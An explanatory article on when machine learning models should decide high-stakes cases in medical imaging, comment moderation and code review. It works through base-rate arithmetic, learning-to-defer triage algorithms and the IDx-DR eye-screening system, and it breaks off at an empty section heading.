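# Risks of letting machine learning models take high-stakes decisions in medicine, content moderation and software review

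## The case for automating high-stakes decisions and the case for keeping people in them

A machine learning model is a program that learns a rule for sorting cases from past examples. For instance, a model trained on enough photographs of eyes that doctors have graded can grade a new photograph. Hospitals, publishers and software companies use such models to read scans, screen readers' comments and check changes to a program before release, which trained people used to do alone. Much of this work involves high-stakes decisions, where an error does serious harm to someone. A missed cancer is the obvious example, but a wrongful account ban or a faulty software release can also do serious harm.

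How much decision-making to hand over to models is an open question. Some of the researchers who state the case for automation most clearly hold roughly the view that models are as good as the experts, or better, but should not decide everything.

### The argument from scarcity

De, Okati and colleagues (2019) write in *Regression Under Human Assistance* that societies rely on experts for consequential decisions but have too few of them, so decisions come late and their quality suffers. Patients in some specialties wait months for a diagnosis, publishers close their comment sections because staff cannot keep up, and developers miss bugs after long hours of code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the product. Meanwhile, models have matched or surpassed the average expert at tasks of this sort. In *Classification Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues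 (2020) write that automation could give patients a diagnosis without the wait, deal with toxic comments before they set off a quarrel, and find bugs without the long hours.

Evidence supports the premise about scarcity. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answered, reports a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists, or 2,313 full-time posts. About four in five department heads knew of a patient whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by the shortage. Nearly a million scan results in England took longer than a month, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. The wait for an interpretation also grew in the United States, by 27% between 2023 and 2024 in a study of 2.9 million outpatient scans described in Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation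 Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026).

In 2022, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* was receiving about 1.7 million comments a month, more than its staff could moderate, according to Nieman Lab.

In software, the shortage of reviewers is newer and comes from automating the writing of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. The volume of proposed changes had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

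A staff shortage does not by itself favour automation, though, because employers can also hire. UK radiology departments spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, extra shifts and temporary doctors. The Royal College estimates that this would pay more than 3,000 consultants, enough to fill the gap, yet 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze that year. In *Why newsrooms are taking comments seriously again*, Whitelaw recalls running the comments at *The Times* of London with six moderators to cover every hour of the week. Requests for more staff failed because managers could not see the returns. Some of the shortage is therefore a budget decision. Hiring stops being a realistic alternative only where the volume is too great for any plausible number of staff. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud, where human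 analysts might review 5% of the thousands of purchases made each day.

Matching the average expert also isn't enough to show that models would improve decisions. A model that only matches the average expert makes decisions of the same quality, but sooner. The case for improvement depends on delay itself being harmful, as it is for a growing tumour, or on experts doing worse at work than in tests because they are tired or rushed. The company that He and colleagues studied shows some sign of rushing. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. This mildly favours automation, but the measure is coarse, and many bugs never lead anyone to undo a change.

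### Full automation, partial automation and advice

"Letting the model decide" covers three arrangements. Under full automation, the model decides every case, and no person reviews a decision before it takes effect. Under partial automation, the model decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. In advisory use, a person decides every case after seeing the model's output.

Most AI in radiology is advisory. Three-quarters of UK departments now use AI, and over half use it to support the interpretation of images. Of those, nearly three-quarters told the Royal College that it had made no difference to their workload. Keeping a doctor on every case makes it hard to relieve the shortage, because radiologists still have just as many scans to read. The shortage is therefore a reason to let models decide some cases alone, but it lends little support to advisory use.

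*The New York Times* partially automated its comment moderation in 2017. Before then, 14 moderators reviewed about 12,000 comments a day, and readers could comment on only about a tenth of articles (Fortune, 2017). Rajadesingan (2026) describes the new system in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*. A model trained on past moderation decisions estimates the probability that each comment would be rejected. Moderators see the comments as dots along a scale of that probability and read samples from different parts of the scale to decide what to publish, so they no longer have to read every comment.

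In software, full automation would mean that a review program alone decides whether to accept each code change. Some developers already fully automate one step of review, writing comments on a colleague's change. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of developers generated such comments with AI and kept a person in the process, while 13% to 23% let the AI do it autonomously. Both groups may use the same tool, but they differ in whether anyone reads its output before it is used.

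An organisation can also move gradually from human review to automation without changing the model. According to *Keeping the conversation clean*, an article in a series sponsored by the filter's vendor, moderators at the *Financial Times* first checked each of the filter's decisions by hand, and the filter took over much of the work after a couple of months of corrections.

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop a model's decisions, before or after they take effect. Deferral means passing a case from the model to a person. The triage rule, which can be a second model, determines which cases to pass on.

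### What a 95% filter does to 100,000 comments

A model's performance in use depends on four interacting numbers. Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of examined cases that are problems. The threshold is the score above which the model acts.

A hypothetical site receives 100,000 comments, 2% of which are toxic, and screens them with a filter that has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

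| | Filter removes | Filter leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |

The filter catches 1,900 toxic comments and misses 100. It also removes 4,900 harmless ones, because 5% of a very large group is a lot of comments. Of the 6,800 removals, 72% are mistakes. In general, the share of removals that are correct equals

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

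Here that is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.049), or 28%. If a fifth of all comments were toxic, the same filter would be right in 83% of its removals. An accuracy figure without a base rate is therefore little help in estimating how many innocent people a system will wrongly flag. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because this filter is right about 95% of comments, while a filter that never removed anything would be right about 98%.

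Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the site raises it, so that specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity drops to 80%. Wrongful removals fall from 4,900 to 980, and missed toxic comments rise from 100 to 400. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A newspaper might well accept this change, but a cancer screening programme probably would not accept a similar one, because a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to another test.

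The site could also automate only part of the work by keeping the original threshold and sending the 6,800 flagged comments to moderators instead of deleting them. The model would clear the other 93,200 comments on its own, people would read about 7% of the total, and most of the 4,900 harmless comments that were flagged should stay up. The 100 harmful comments the model missed would stay up too, because nobody would review them. The scheme depends on moderators being willing to overrule the model. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes them less likely to do so, and trials with doctors have measured the size of this effect.

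### Equal averages, unequal cases

The main objection to full automation is that even if models match the average expert, they do worse than people on some cases, where their error rate is far above their own average. De and colleagues raise this objection themselves, directly after stating the case for automation.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor and a model each read 1,000 scans, of which 900 are routine and 100 are unusual. The doctor gets 4% of both kinds wrong, for a total of 40 errors. The model also makes 40 errors, but it gets 1% of the routine scans wrong and 31% of the unusual ones. If the model read only the routine scans and the doctor read only the unusual ones, they would make 13 errors in total, 9 by the model and 4 by the doctor.

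Real data show a smaller gain of the same kind. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, damage from high blood sugar that can cause blindness. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and a model alone had a rate of 4%. Dividing the photographs between the model and the doctors lowered the rate to about 3.5%, even though the model was more accurate on average. Part of the gain came from how unevenly the model's mistakes were spread. It made none on roughly 40% of the photographs and far more than its average on a small set. The rest came from the time that automation freed, which let several doctors look at each remaining photograph.

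The same unevenness is an argument for automation as well, which people who cite this work against full automation tend to leave out. Raghu and colleagues consider a planner who thinks a machine's error worse than a human's and counts it λ times as heavily. The planner then wants to minimise

λ × (the model's errors on the cases it decides) + (people's errors on the cases they decide).

Full automation and no automation are the two extreme ways of splitting cases between a model and people. A large λ, which penalizes machine errors heavily, need not send every case to people. Where the model makes no errors, the penalty is zero, so even a planner who strongly dislikes machine error has reason to automate those cases. It may therefore make sense to give a model some of the cases even if it is worse than people on average.

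This assumes that someone can tell the two groups of cases apart in advance. The simplest triage rule sends a person every case where the model's confidence is low. That requires calibration, meaning agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A badly calibrated model will be confidently wrong on cases that a person should have seen. Even good calibration doesn't show whether a person would do better. Leitão and colleagues explain that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases that are hard for it, in which case their time is better used elsewhere. De and colleagues designed their algorithms to decide which cases should go to the model and which to people.

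The pattern seen with eye photographs also appears in comment moderation. netidee's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports tests of language models on more than 11,000 German comments that professional moderators had labelled. Extra context, such as the article's title, helped larger models fairly consistently but sometimes made smaller ones less accurate. Showing a model similar past comments helped on some moderation tasks but not on others. A single score for comment moderation would hide these differences.

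### Reasons that do not depend on who scores higher

Other reasons for keeping people involved would stand even if the model won every test.

One reason to keep people in high-stakes decisions is that the cases a model meets in use may differ from those it was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. The shift can be unintended, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or an opponent can cause it deliberately. Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their methods in response to the systems that catch them, and comment moderators have the same worry about new forms of abuse, according to interview research that Rajadesingan reviews. People are slower than models but can learn to recognise a new trick from a few examples. Deferral, in which a model passes some cases to a person, is a limited safeguard here because the shift that causes the model's errors can also stop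 it from passing those cases on. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work that simple deferral rules based on the model's own score can fail under distribution shift.

Scale changes the character of mistakes. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, by the account in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content with no prior human review, and TikTok reported that 97.6% of those decisions proved accurate. That is a good rate. It also leaves something like 2.5 million decisions in six months that did not. A human workforce with the same error rate would make as many mistakes, so the raw number is no argument against machines. The difference is that a thousand moderators err in a thousand ways, while one model makes the same error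 on every similar post, and the cost lands on the same sort of user each time. (A uniform error is also easier to fix, once somebody has noticed it.)

A model's errors may fall mostly on one group. It can have excellent overall sensitivity but still miss many cases among patients with darker skin, or in a dialect that its training examples barely contained. Rajadesingan cites criticism that moderation systems are poor at recognising culturally coded abuse, especially in the Global South. People are prejudiced too, and I see no general reason to expect their decisions to be fairer than a model's. Leitão and colleagues see dividing cases between people and models as a chance to reduce unequal errors, but also as a threat, since a triage rule that ignores groups can widen existing gaps.

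Accountability is another concern. Dana Mahr, who leads a German research project on automated moderation, says in ITAS's *AGORA-KI* that public debate is increasingly shaped by "systems that are not themselves accountable". Adding a person does not automatically fix this, because taking responsibility for a decision requires the time and authority to say no. A reviewer who approves twice as many changes as before, mostly without comment, may add little more than a name to the record. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks of sharing a decision between a model and a human.

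Finally, people harmed by a decision need a way to appeal it. The European Commission reports that users in the EU have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint channels since the Digital Services Act gave them the right to, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users took to that outside body, whose reviewers disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where they could see the content. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and neither separates machine decisions from human ones. They do show that platforms corrected a very large number of mistakes only because users could complain.

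### If the model were better at everything

If a model becomes better than people on every kind of case, including unusual scans, the accuracy argument for partial automation no longer holds. Sending a case to a person would then increase the expected number of errors under any triage rule.

The condition is strict because the model has to outperform people who have all the time that automation would free, such as three doctors conferring over one difficult photograph, and not just one hurried doctor. The comparison also has to allow for information that people have and the model never receives, such as what the patient mentioned on the way out or why a strange-looking piece of code is there. A model could still meet this standard, and anyone who defends human decisions on accuracy alone would then have to accept the result.

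The other reasons for keeping people involved remain, but most of them don't require a person to decide each case. To detect distribution shift, people need to regularly check a sample of decisions against the truth, and to detect unequal errors, they need to do the same check for each group. Responsibility requires a named person who can switch the system off. Appeals are compatible with full automation because they come after the decision has taken effect. A site could have all these forms of human oversight and still let a model remove every toxic comment by itself.

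This scheme suits medicine less well. A user can notice that a comment has disappeared and object, but a patient whose scan the model wrongly clears has no reason to appeal, and the error surfaces months or years later as a tumour. When harm is hard to notice and hard to undo, checking decisions afterwards is a poor substitute for checking them beforehand. Checking also depends on people staying good at it, and they can lose their ability at a task after a machine takes it over or assists with it, which is known as deskilling. A radiologist who reads only a small audit sample each month may, after some years, no longer be able to tell when the model is wrong.

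## Dividing cases between a model and a human expert

Partial automation depends on a triage rule that assigns each case to the model or a human expert before anyone knows the right answer. Machine learning researchers call building such rules *learning to defer*. They treat it as an optimisation problem of choosing which cases people should take, given limited human time, so that people and the model together make as few errors as possible.

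### One thousand cases

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 scans to read. On the 800 easy ones, a model errs 2% of the time and a doctor 9%. On the 200 hard ones, the model errs 32% of the time and the doctor 14%.

| Who decides | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Doctors decide everything | 72 | 28 | 100 |
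| Model takes the easy cases, doctors the hard ones | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Doctors take 100 hard and 100 easy cases | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Doctors take the hard cases but err on 35% of them | 16 | 70 | 86 |

The model makes fewer errors than the doctors overall, but a perfect split of the cases would still cut the model's errors by almost half. A real triage rule would probably do no better than the fourth row, where doctors spend half their time on easy cases, on which they do worse than the model. Each hard case sent to a doctor saves 0.18 errors on average, and each easy one adds 0.07. If the doctors take 200 cases, more than 56 must be hard for total errors to fall. A rule that picked 200 cases at random would include about 40 hard ones and raise the total to 84 errors, more than the model makes alone.

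In the last row, the triage rule sends every hard case to a doctor, but the total is still higher than the model's own because the doctors do slightly worse than the model on those cases.

### From rejecting cases to deferring them

The oldest triage rules don't take the human expert into account. With a *reject option*, a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces this idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. In the usual version, each refusal carries a fixed penalty. Such a rule doesn't depend on how accurate the doctors are, so it would make the same choices in the third and last rows of the table.

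De and colleagues describe two triage rules from the work of Raghu and colleagues, who studied the eye photographs. One rule gives people the cases on which the model is least certain. The other uses two extra models to predict the machine's error and the human error on each case, and gives people the cases where the gap between the two is largest. The second rule could avoid the mistake in the last row. Under both rules, however, the classifier learns from all the training cases, as if it would decide every case.

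Madras and colleagues first formulated learning to defer in 2018. They showed, according to Mou and colleagues, that a rule that accounts for the expert's strengths and biases can be more accurate and fairer than a fixed reject rule.

### Choosing the cases and fitting the model together

In *Classification Under Human Assistance*, De and colleagues choose the cases for people and train the model in a single problem. They start from a set V of past cases, each with a description x and a correct answer y. From these they pick a set S of at most n cases for people, along with the model's settings θ, so as to minimise

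(sum of human errors on the cases in S) + (sum of the model's errors on all other cases, given θ).

The limit n exists because people are usually paid per case. The model is a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and incurs a penalty for every training case that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. De and colleagues score human judgements with the same kind of penalty, so that the model's total penalty can be compared with the humans'.

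Which cases should go to people depends on where the model's decision boundary sits, and the best boundary depends on which cases people take. A few unusual scans can shift the boundary away from where it works best for ordinary scans. Once people take the unusual scans, the boundary moves, and some cases that were hard for the model become easy.

This makes the problem difficult to solve exactly. Standard methods quickly find the best boundary for any given S, but with 240 training images, of which people may take 48, there are about 10^51 possible sets. That number alone doesn't prove the problem is hard, since sorting a list also has an enormous number of possible outcomes and is easy. The proof uses a special case in which people never make mistakes. The task is then to discard the n points that worsen the fit most and fit the rest as well as possible, which other researchers had already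 proved to be NP-hard. A fast exact method for dividing cases would therefore solve that older problem too. Nobody knows an algorithm for NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable on every large instance, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

De and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation. They rewrite the goal as maximising g(S) − c(S), where g(S) is the drop in the model's total penalty when it no longer has to fit the cases in S, and c(S) is the human error on those cases. A greedy algorithm then builds S one case at a time, over n rounds:

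1. For every case still with the model, it computes how much the model's penalty would fall if people took that case.
2. It multiplies this saving by a weight and subtracts the human error on the case.
3. It hands over the case with the highest result, provided the result is above zero.

The weight in round i, counting from 0, is (1 − γ/n)^(n − i − 1). It rises to 1 in the final round, so a case needs a larger saving to qualify in earlier rounds. Because of the condition in step 3, the algorithm can assign fewer than n cases to people.

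The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how savings combine. It is 1 if handing over a group of cases never saves more than the sum of what each would save alone, and lower if groups can save more than that. If S* is the best possible set, the algorithm's choice satisfies

g(S) − c(S) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × g(S*) − c(S*).

With γ = 1, the right-hand side is 63% of the best set's saving, minus the best set's human error. That would be useful, but the values of γ that De and colleagues can prove are much lower. For the usual kind of support vector machine, the provable value is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, and on some datasets the true value is zero. In the simplest variant, where a line separates the two classes perfectly, γ is at least one divided by the number of training cases. With 240 images, that guarantees only 0.4% of the best set's saving, minus its human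 error. One variant, whose boundary has to pass through a fixed point, avoids this problem. De and colleagues list tighter bounds as future work, because the algorithm did far better in their experiments than the theory guarantees. The guarantee also covers only the training cases.

S contains only old cases, so new ones need a further step. De and colleagues train a second model on the old cases, labelled by whether they ended up in S, to route each new case to the classifier or to a person. In their medical experiments, this second model's only input was the case's distance from the classifier's boundary. The method therefore routes new cases by another confidence rule. Its advantage over the rule based on the classifier's uncertainty must come mainly from the boundary, which the algorithm fitted without the awkward cases.

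The earlier *Regression Under Human Assistance*, also by De and colleagues, solves the same problem for ridge regression, which predicts a number such as a severity score and penalises large coefficients. That version is also NP-hard and has a greedy algorithm with a guarantee. Under the conditions of the proof, each handover lowers the training penalty, so this algorithm always uses up the full n, which can be too many. When De and colleagues simulated people who were accurate on only some of the images, total error fell until people had about as many images as they could read well, then rose.

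One pair of images shows the kind of case the algorithm sends to people. Neither eye had drusen (yellow deposits under the retina), but one had similar-looking yellow spots from diabetic retinopathy. The algorithm sent the image with the spots to people and left the other to the model.

### Three sets of retinal images and a simulated doctor

De and colleagues tested the classification method on three public image sets. They counted the two lowest severity grades as one class and the remaining grades as the other.

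| Image set | Images | Condition graded | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor | 400 | Retinopathy, four grades | 0.15 |
| Stare | 373 | Retinal haemorrhage, five grades | 0.14 |
| Aptos | 705 | Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 0.20 |

De and colleagues trained the model on 60% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, with people taking at most a fifth of the cases. People alone were more accurate than the model alone on Messidor and Stare, but less accurate on Aptos. On all three datasets, giving some cases to people worked better than full automation. The greedy algorithm also beat both simpler triage rules at most levels of automation. But the test sets were small. Messidor's had 160 images, so a difference of two percentage points is about three images.

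De and colleagues simulated the human judgements in these experiments. Each image came with one grade from one expert, which they took as the truth. They then generated "human" grades by random draws weighted towards that grade, and varied the weights between the image sets so that people would be better than the model on some and worse on others. The error rates of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.20 are therefore settings of the experiment and do not measure how well doctors read retinas.

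The simulation also can't test what matters most, whether doctors do well on the particular images the model gets wrong, because a simulated doctor's chance of error depends only on the image's grade. By the weights in the paper's appendix, the simulated doctor for Aptos puts a third of the healthiest eyes in the diseased class and misses about 1.5% of the severe cases, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. The simulation can show that the algorithm finds a good division of cases if one exists. The work by Raghu and colleagues is better evidence that such a division exists, because it used real doctors' grades.

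De and colleagues also raised the simulated human error on Aptos. When people were accurate, results improved as they handled more images. When human error was high, deferral stopped helping, as in the last row of the 1,000-case table. In a separate test on artificial data, the algorithm handed over fewer cases than it was allowed to when human error was high.

One experiment in the regression paper did use real people's judgements. It covered about 25,000 tweets, each scored for hatefulness by three to five crowd workers. The experiment treated the average of those scores as the correct answer, so each worker's score was part of the standard used to judge it. This may make people look more accurate than they are.

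### The best rule for a given model

The greedy algorithm gives little idea of what a good triage rule looks like. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that for any fixed model the best rule has a simple form. A case should go to a person if

(expected model error on the case) − (expected human error on the case) > t.

The threshold t is zero when human time is unlimited. When time is short, t rises until the number of deferred cases fits the budget. In the 1,000-case example, the model's error rate minus the doctors' is −7 percentage points for easy cases and +18 for hard ones, so the hard cases go to doctors. If doctors err on 35% of hard cases, the difference for those cases becomes −3 points, no cases go to doctors, and the total stays at 80 errors.

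The human error in this rule has to be the average error of the individual people who might get the case, not the error of their average opinion. If three doctors grade an eye 1, 3 and 5 and the true grade is 3, their average is correct, but a patient who sees only one of them has a two-in-three chance of a wrong grade.

Okati and colleagues also showed that a model trained for full automation is usually wrong for a divided workload, because it was trained partly on cases that people will decide. Their algorithm selects the cases the current model should keep, retrains the model on those alone, and repeats. On a toy problem with 72 data points, the average squared error was 0.0053 under full automation. Adding the best triage rule to the same model reduced the error to 0.0020, and retraining the model on its share of the cases reduced it to 0.0009.

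That last gain depends on using the retrained model with its own triage rule. When Okati and colleagues combined it with the rule meant for the original model, the error rose to 0.0031, higher than without retraining. A specialised model is accurate on the cases its own rule assigns to it but may be very inaccurate on others. A hospital that adjusted the rule, or used the model to clear the doctors' backlog during a staff shortage, would be applying it to cases it was not retrained to handle.

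The rule also depends on the expected errors on a new case, which nobody knows at the time of decision. Okati and colleagues approximate the rule with a second model, as De and colleagues do. On real data, their method had its lowest error when people could take up to 80% of a set of tweets, or 60% of a set of galaxy images. Giving people that many cases would do little to relieve a shortage of staff. These limits may be too high, though, because the correct answer was again taken to be the majority view of the same people whose accuracy was being measured.

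Mozannar and Sontag had found another way to train the classifier and the triage rule together in 2020, which Mou and colleagues set out. A classifier that chooses among K classes gets one additional output, "defer". For each training case, the quantity to minimise is

−log(share of the correct class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer"),

where the shares of all K + 1 outputs add up to 1. The first term pushes up the score of the correct class. The second pushes up the score of "defer", but only on cases that the expert got right. At the minimum, the system defers whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class. This is the rule that Okati and colleagues derived, for the situation where human time is unlimited.

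### Why confidence is not enough

All these methods need records of how people did on the same cases as the model, and such records are expensive. If a model and a doctor are both well calibrated, it seems that the more confident of the two should decide, without any need for these records.

An example shows how this can fail. A model and a doctor each estimate the probability of illness for 100 patients, who fall into four groups.

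| Patients | Truth | Model's estimate | Doctor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All ill | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | All healthy | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | All healthy | 40% | 80% |
| 40 | 20 ill, 20 healthy | 40% | 40% |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 50 patients whose chance of illness the model estimates at 80%, 40 are ill, and of the 50 it puts at 40%, 20 are ill. The same is true of the doctor's estimates. Either one alone would misclassify 30 patients.

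Now the hospital lets the model decide where it is more confident, at 80%, and defers the other 50 patients to the doctor. The model calls 10 healthy patients ill. The doctor calls another 10 healthy patients ill and misses 20 who are ill. Together they make 40 errors, more than either would make alone. When the doctor estimates an 80% chance of illness, four in five of those patients are ill overall, but every deferred patient with that estimate is healthy.

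Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this problem is general. They showed that if a fixed method for turning the calibrated estimates of two or more parties into yes-or-no decisions never does worse than the *least* accurate party, it must follow the same party essentially all the time. Averaging the estimates, taking a majority vote and trusting the most confident party all do worse than the least accurate party in some situations.

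The one exception to the theorem is that it is safe to follow a party that is calibrated and completely certain, because no other information could change the answer. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest having either the person or the model make the decisions, with the other stepping in only to correct obvious mistakes. A party that is 95% certain doesn't qualify, because it may be right much less than 95% of the time in the cases where the two disagree.

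The result applies to methods that use only the estimates. It doesn't rule out learning to defer, which uses records of both the model and the expert on the same cases. In the example, anyone with such records would notice that the patients on whom model and doctor disagree are all healthy. Treating them as healthy would cut the errors to 20. Peng and colleagues conclude that such records are necessary for any guarantee, unless the two make independent errors, which nobody can ensure for a person and a model.

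### Experts who tire, and experts who see an odd mix of cases

Records of human performance are useful only if people keep performing that way. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. A triage rule trained on the average would defer too little at the start of a shift and too much later. In the 1,000-case example, deferring the hard cases reduces errors as long as doctors err on fewer than 32% of them. A rule that ignores the time of day would keep deferring cases to a tired doctor whose error rate on them had risen above 32%.

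Mou and colleagues' solution is to give the part of the system that decides on deferral a memory of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires over each working day and recovers less towards the end of the week. With standard learning to defer, the system had a 0.792 probability of scoring a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. Adding the memory raised this to 0.836. The simulated pattern came from a real study of fatigue, but they amplified it to make differences between methods show, so real gains would probably be smaller. They also tested the method on ordinary photographs, using the recorded answers of three human annotators. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

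Most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern over time. On the photographs, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it gets no evidence that the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that a running record of someone's mistakes could be used to monitor staff.

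*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) looks at errors that the triage rule itself may cause, unlike fatigue, which would affect people under any rule. The researchers first trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung appeared in only 3.2% of the training cases. When the methods sent about a tenth of all scans to people, those scans included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If 1,000 new scans had the same mix, a doctor would get 100 scans with 12 to 15 of the 32 collapsed lungs, and the rest would stay with the model. Sending rare and dangerous cases to a doctor is desirable, but the doctor would no longer see the mix of cases they are used to. The distortion can be much greater. When the researchers made one class of tweet scarce in training, its share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about nine-tenths.

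Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw an even mix and others saw mostly one kind. Those who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on the *common* kind, whichever it was. The researchers had also considered the opposite effect, known from airport screening, in which people overlook rare targets. Their data fit better with an effect seen in multiple-choice exams, where students begin to doubt an answer that comes up too many times in a row. This explanation rests on exploratory analysis, and the researchers deliberately chose a task that needed no expertise. A radiologist who knows that the deferred cases are an unusual mix may not react in the same way.

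Even so, the finding undermines the assumption in De and colleagues' mathematics that human error on a given case stays the same whichever other cases people receive. If people's accuracy depends on the mix of cases, human error changes with S, and a division that looks best on old records may not be the best one in use.

### Measuring the effect of deferral

Old records can't settle how well people would do on the cases a model defers to them, because the records come from people who saw the ordinary mix of cases. Okati et al. and De et al. both call for experiments that intervene in a real application. These experiments should measure the causal effect of deferral, which is the difference between the errors people make on deferred cases and the errors the model would have made on them.

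The simplest way to measure the effect of deferring cases is to have the model record an answer on every deferred case without showing it to anyone. In the fourth row of the 1,000-case table, the model would have made 34 errors on the 200 deferred cases, and the doctors made 23. The difference of 11 accounts for the whole drop from 80 errors to 69. Counting these errors requires a source of truth other than the doctor's verdict, such as a biopsy or the patient's later history.

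If the model's answers are missing, a hospital can compare cases just above and just below the threshold for deferral. These cases are nearly alike except in who decided them, so a jump in the error rate at the threshold is probably due to the switch between model and human. The comparison covers only borderline cases, so it can mislead. If human time is unlimited, the best rule sets the threshold where people and the model do equally well. A hospital using that rule would find no effect at the threshold, even if deferral prevented many errors on harder cases.

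A randomised trial avoids this by sending some cases from the whole range to the model and others to people, regardless of the triage rule. It would also measure people's accuracy on the mix of cases they normally receive, as long as the random cases are few enough to barely change that mix. The drawback is that researchers would knowingly send some patients' scans to the reader expected, under the triage rule, to do worse.

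## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken at a family doctor's office. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. The manufacturer, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the program is called LumineticsCore. The trials of IDx-DR involved real patients and clinic staff, whereas De and colleagues had to simulate the doctors in their retinal experiments.

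Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak and bleed, and in the most advanced form, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new ones grow. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) puts the number of adults with diabetes at 589 million, about 30% of whom have retinopathy. The world has some 233,000 ophthalmologists, most of them in rich countries, but about 80% of people with diabetes live in poorer countries. Even in the United States, fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes get the recommended exams.

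Screening can work without AI. England began a national programme in 2003 in which trained people grade the photographs. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there. The case for IDx-DR is strongest where no such programme exists.

### From photograph to referral

A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye with one particular camera, the Topcon NW400. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Software sends the four images to the manufacturer's server, where one algorithm checks their focus, exposure and colour, and whether they show the right part of the retina. If they pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into one answer. Retinal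 Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes two possible answers. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months.

If the images fail the quality check, the operator tries again, up to three times in the trial that led to authorisation. The operator then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. A patient who still has no result should see an eye specialist, according to the FDA's summary of its decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. A cataract or serious retinopathy may be spoiling the images.

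Marking an image as ungradable is a form of deferral. The triage rule tests the quality of the photograph, not the model's confidence in its diagnosis, so it can stop a blurred image before the diagnostic algorithm produces a confident but wrong result. It does not protect against errors on a sharp photograph of something absent from the model's training data.

IDx-DR is also only partly automated. Patients with a positive result or no result go on to a specialist, so the model's decision is final only when the result is negative.

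### The trial behind the authorisation

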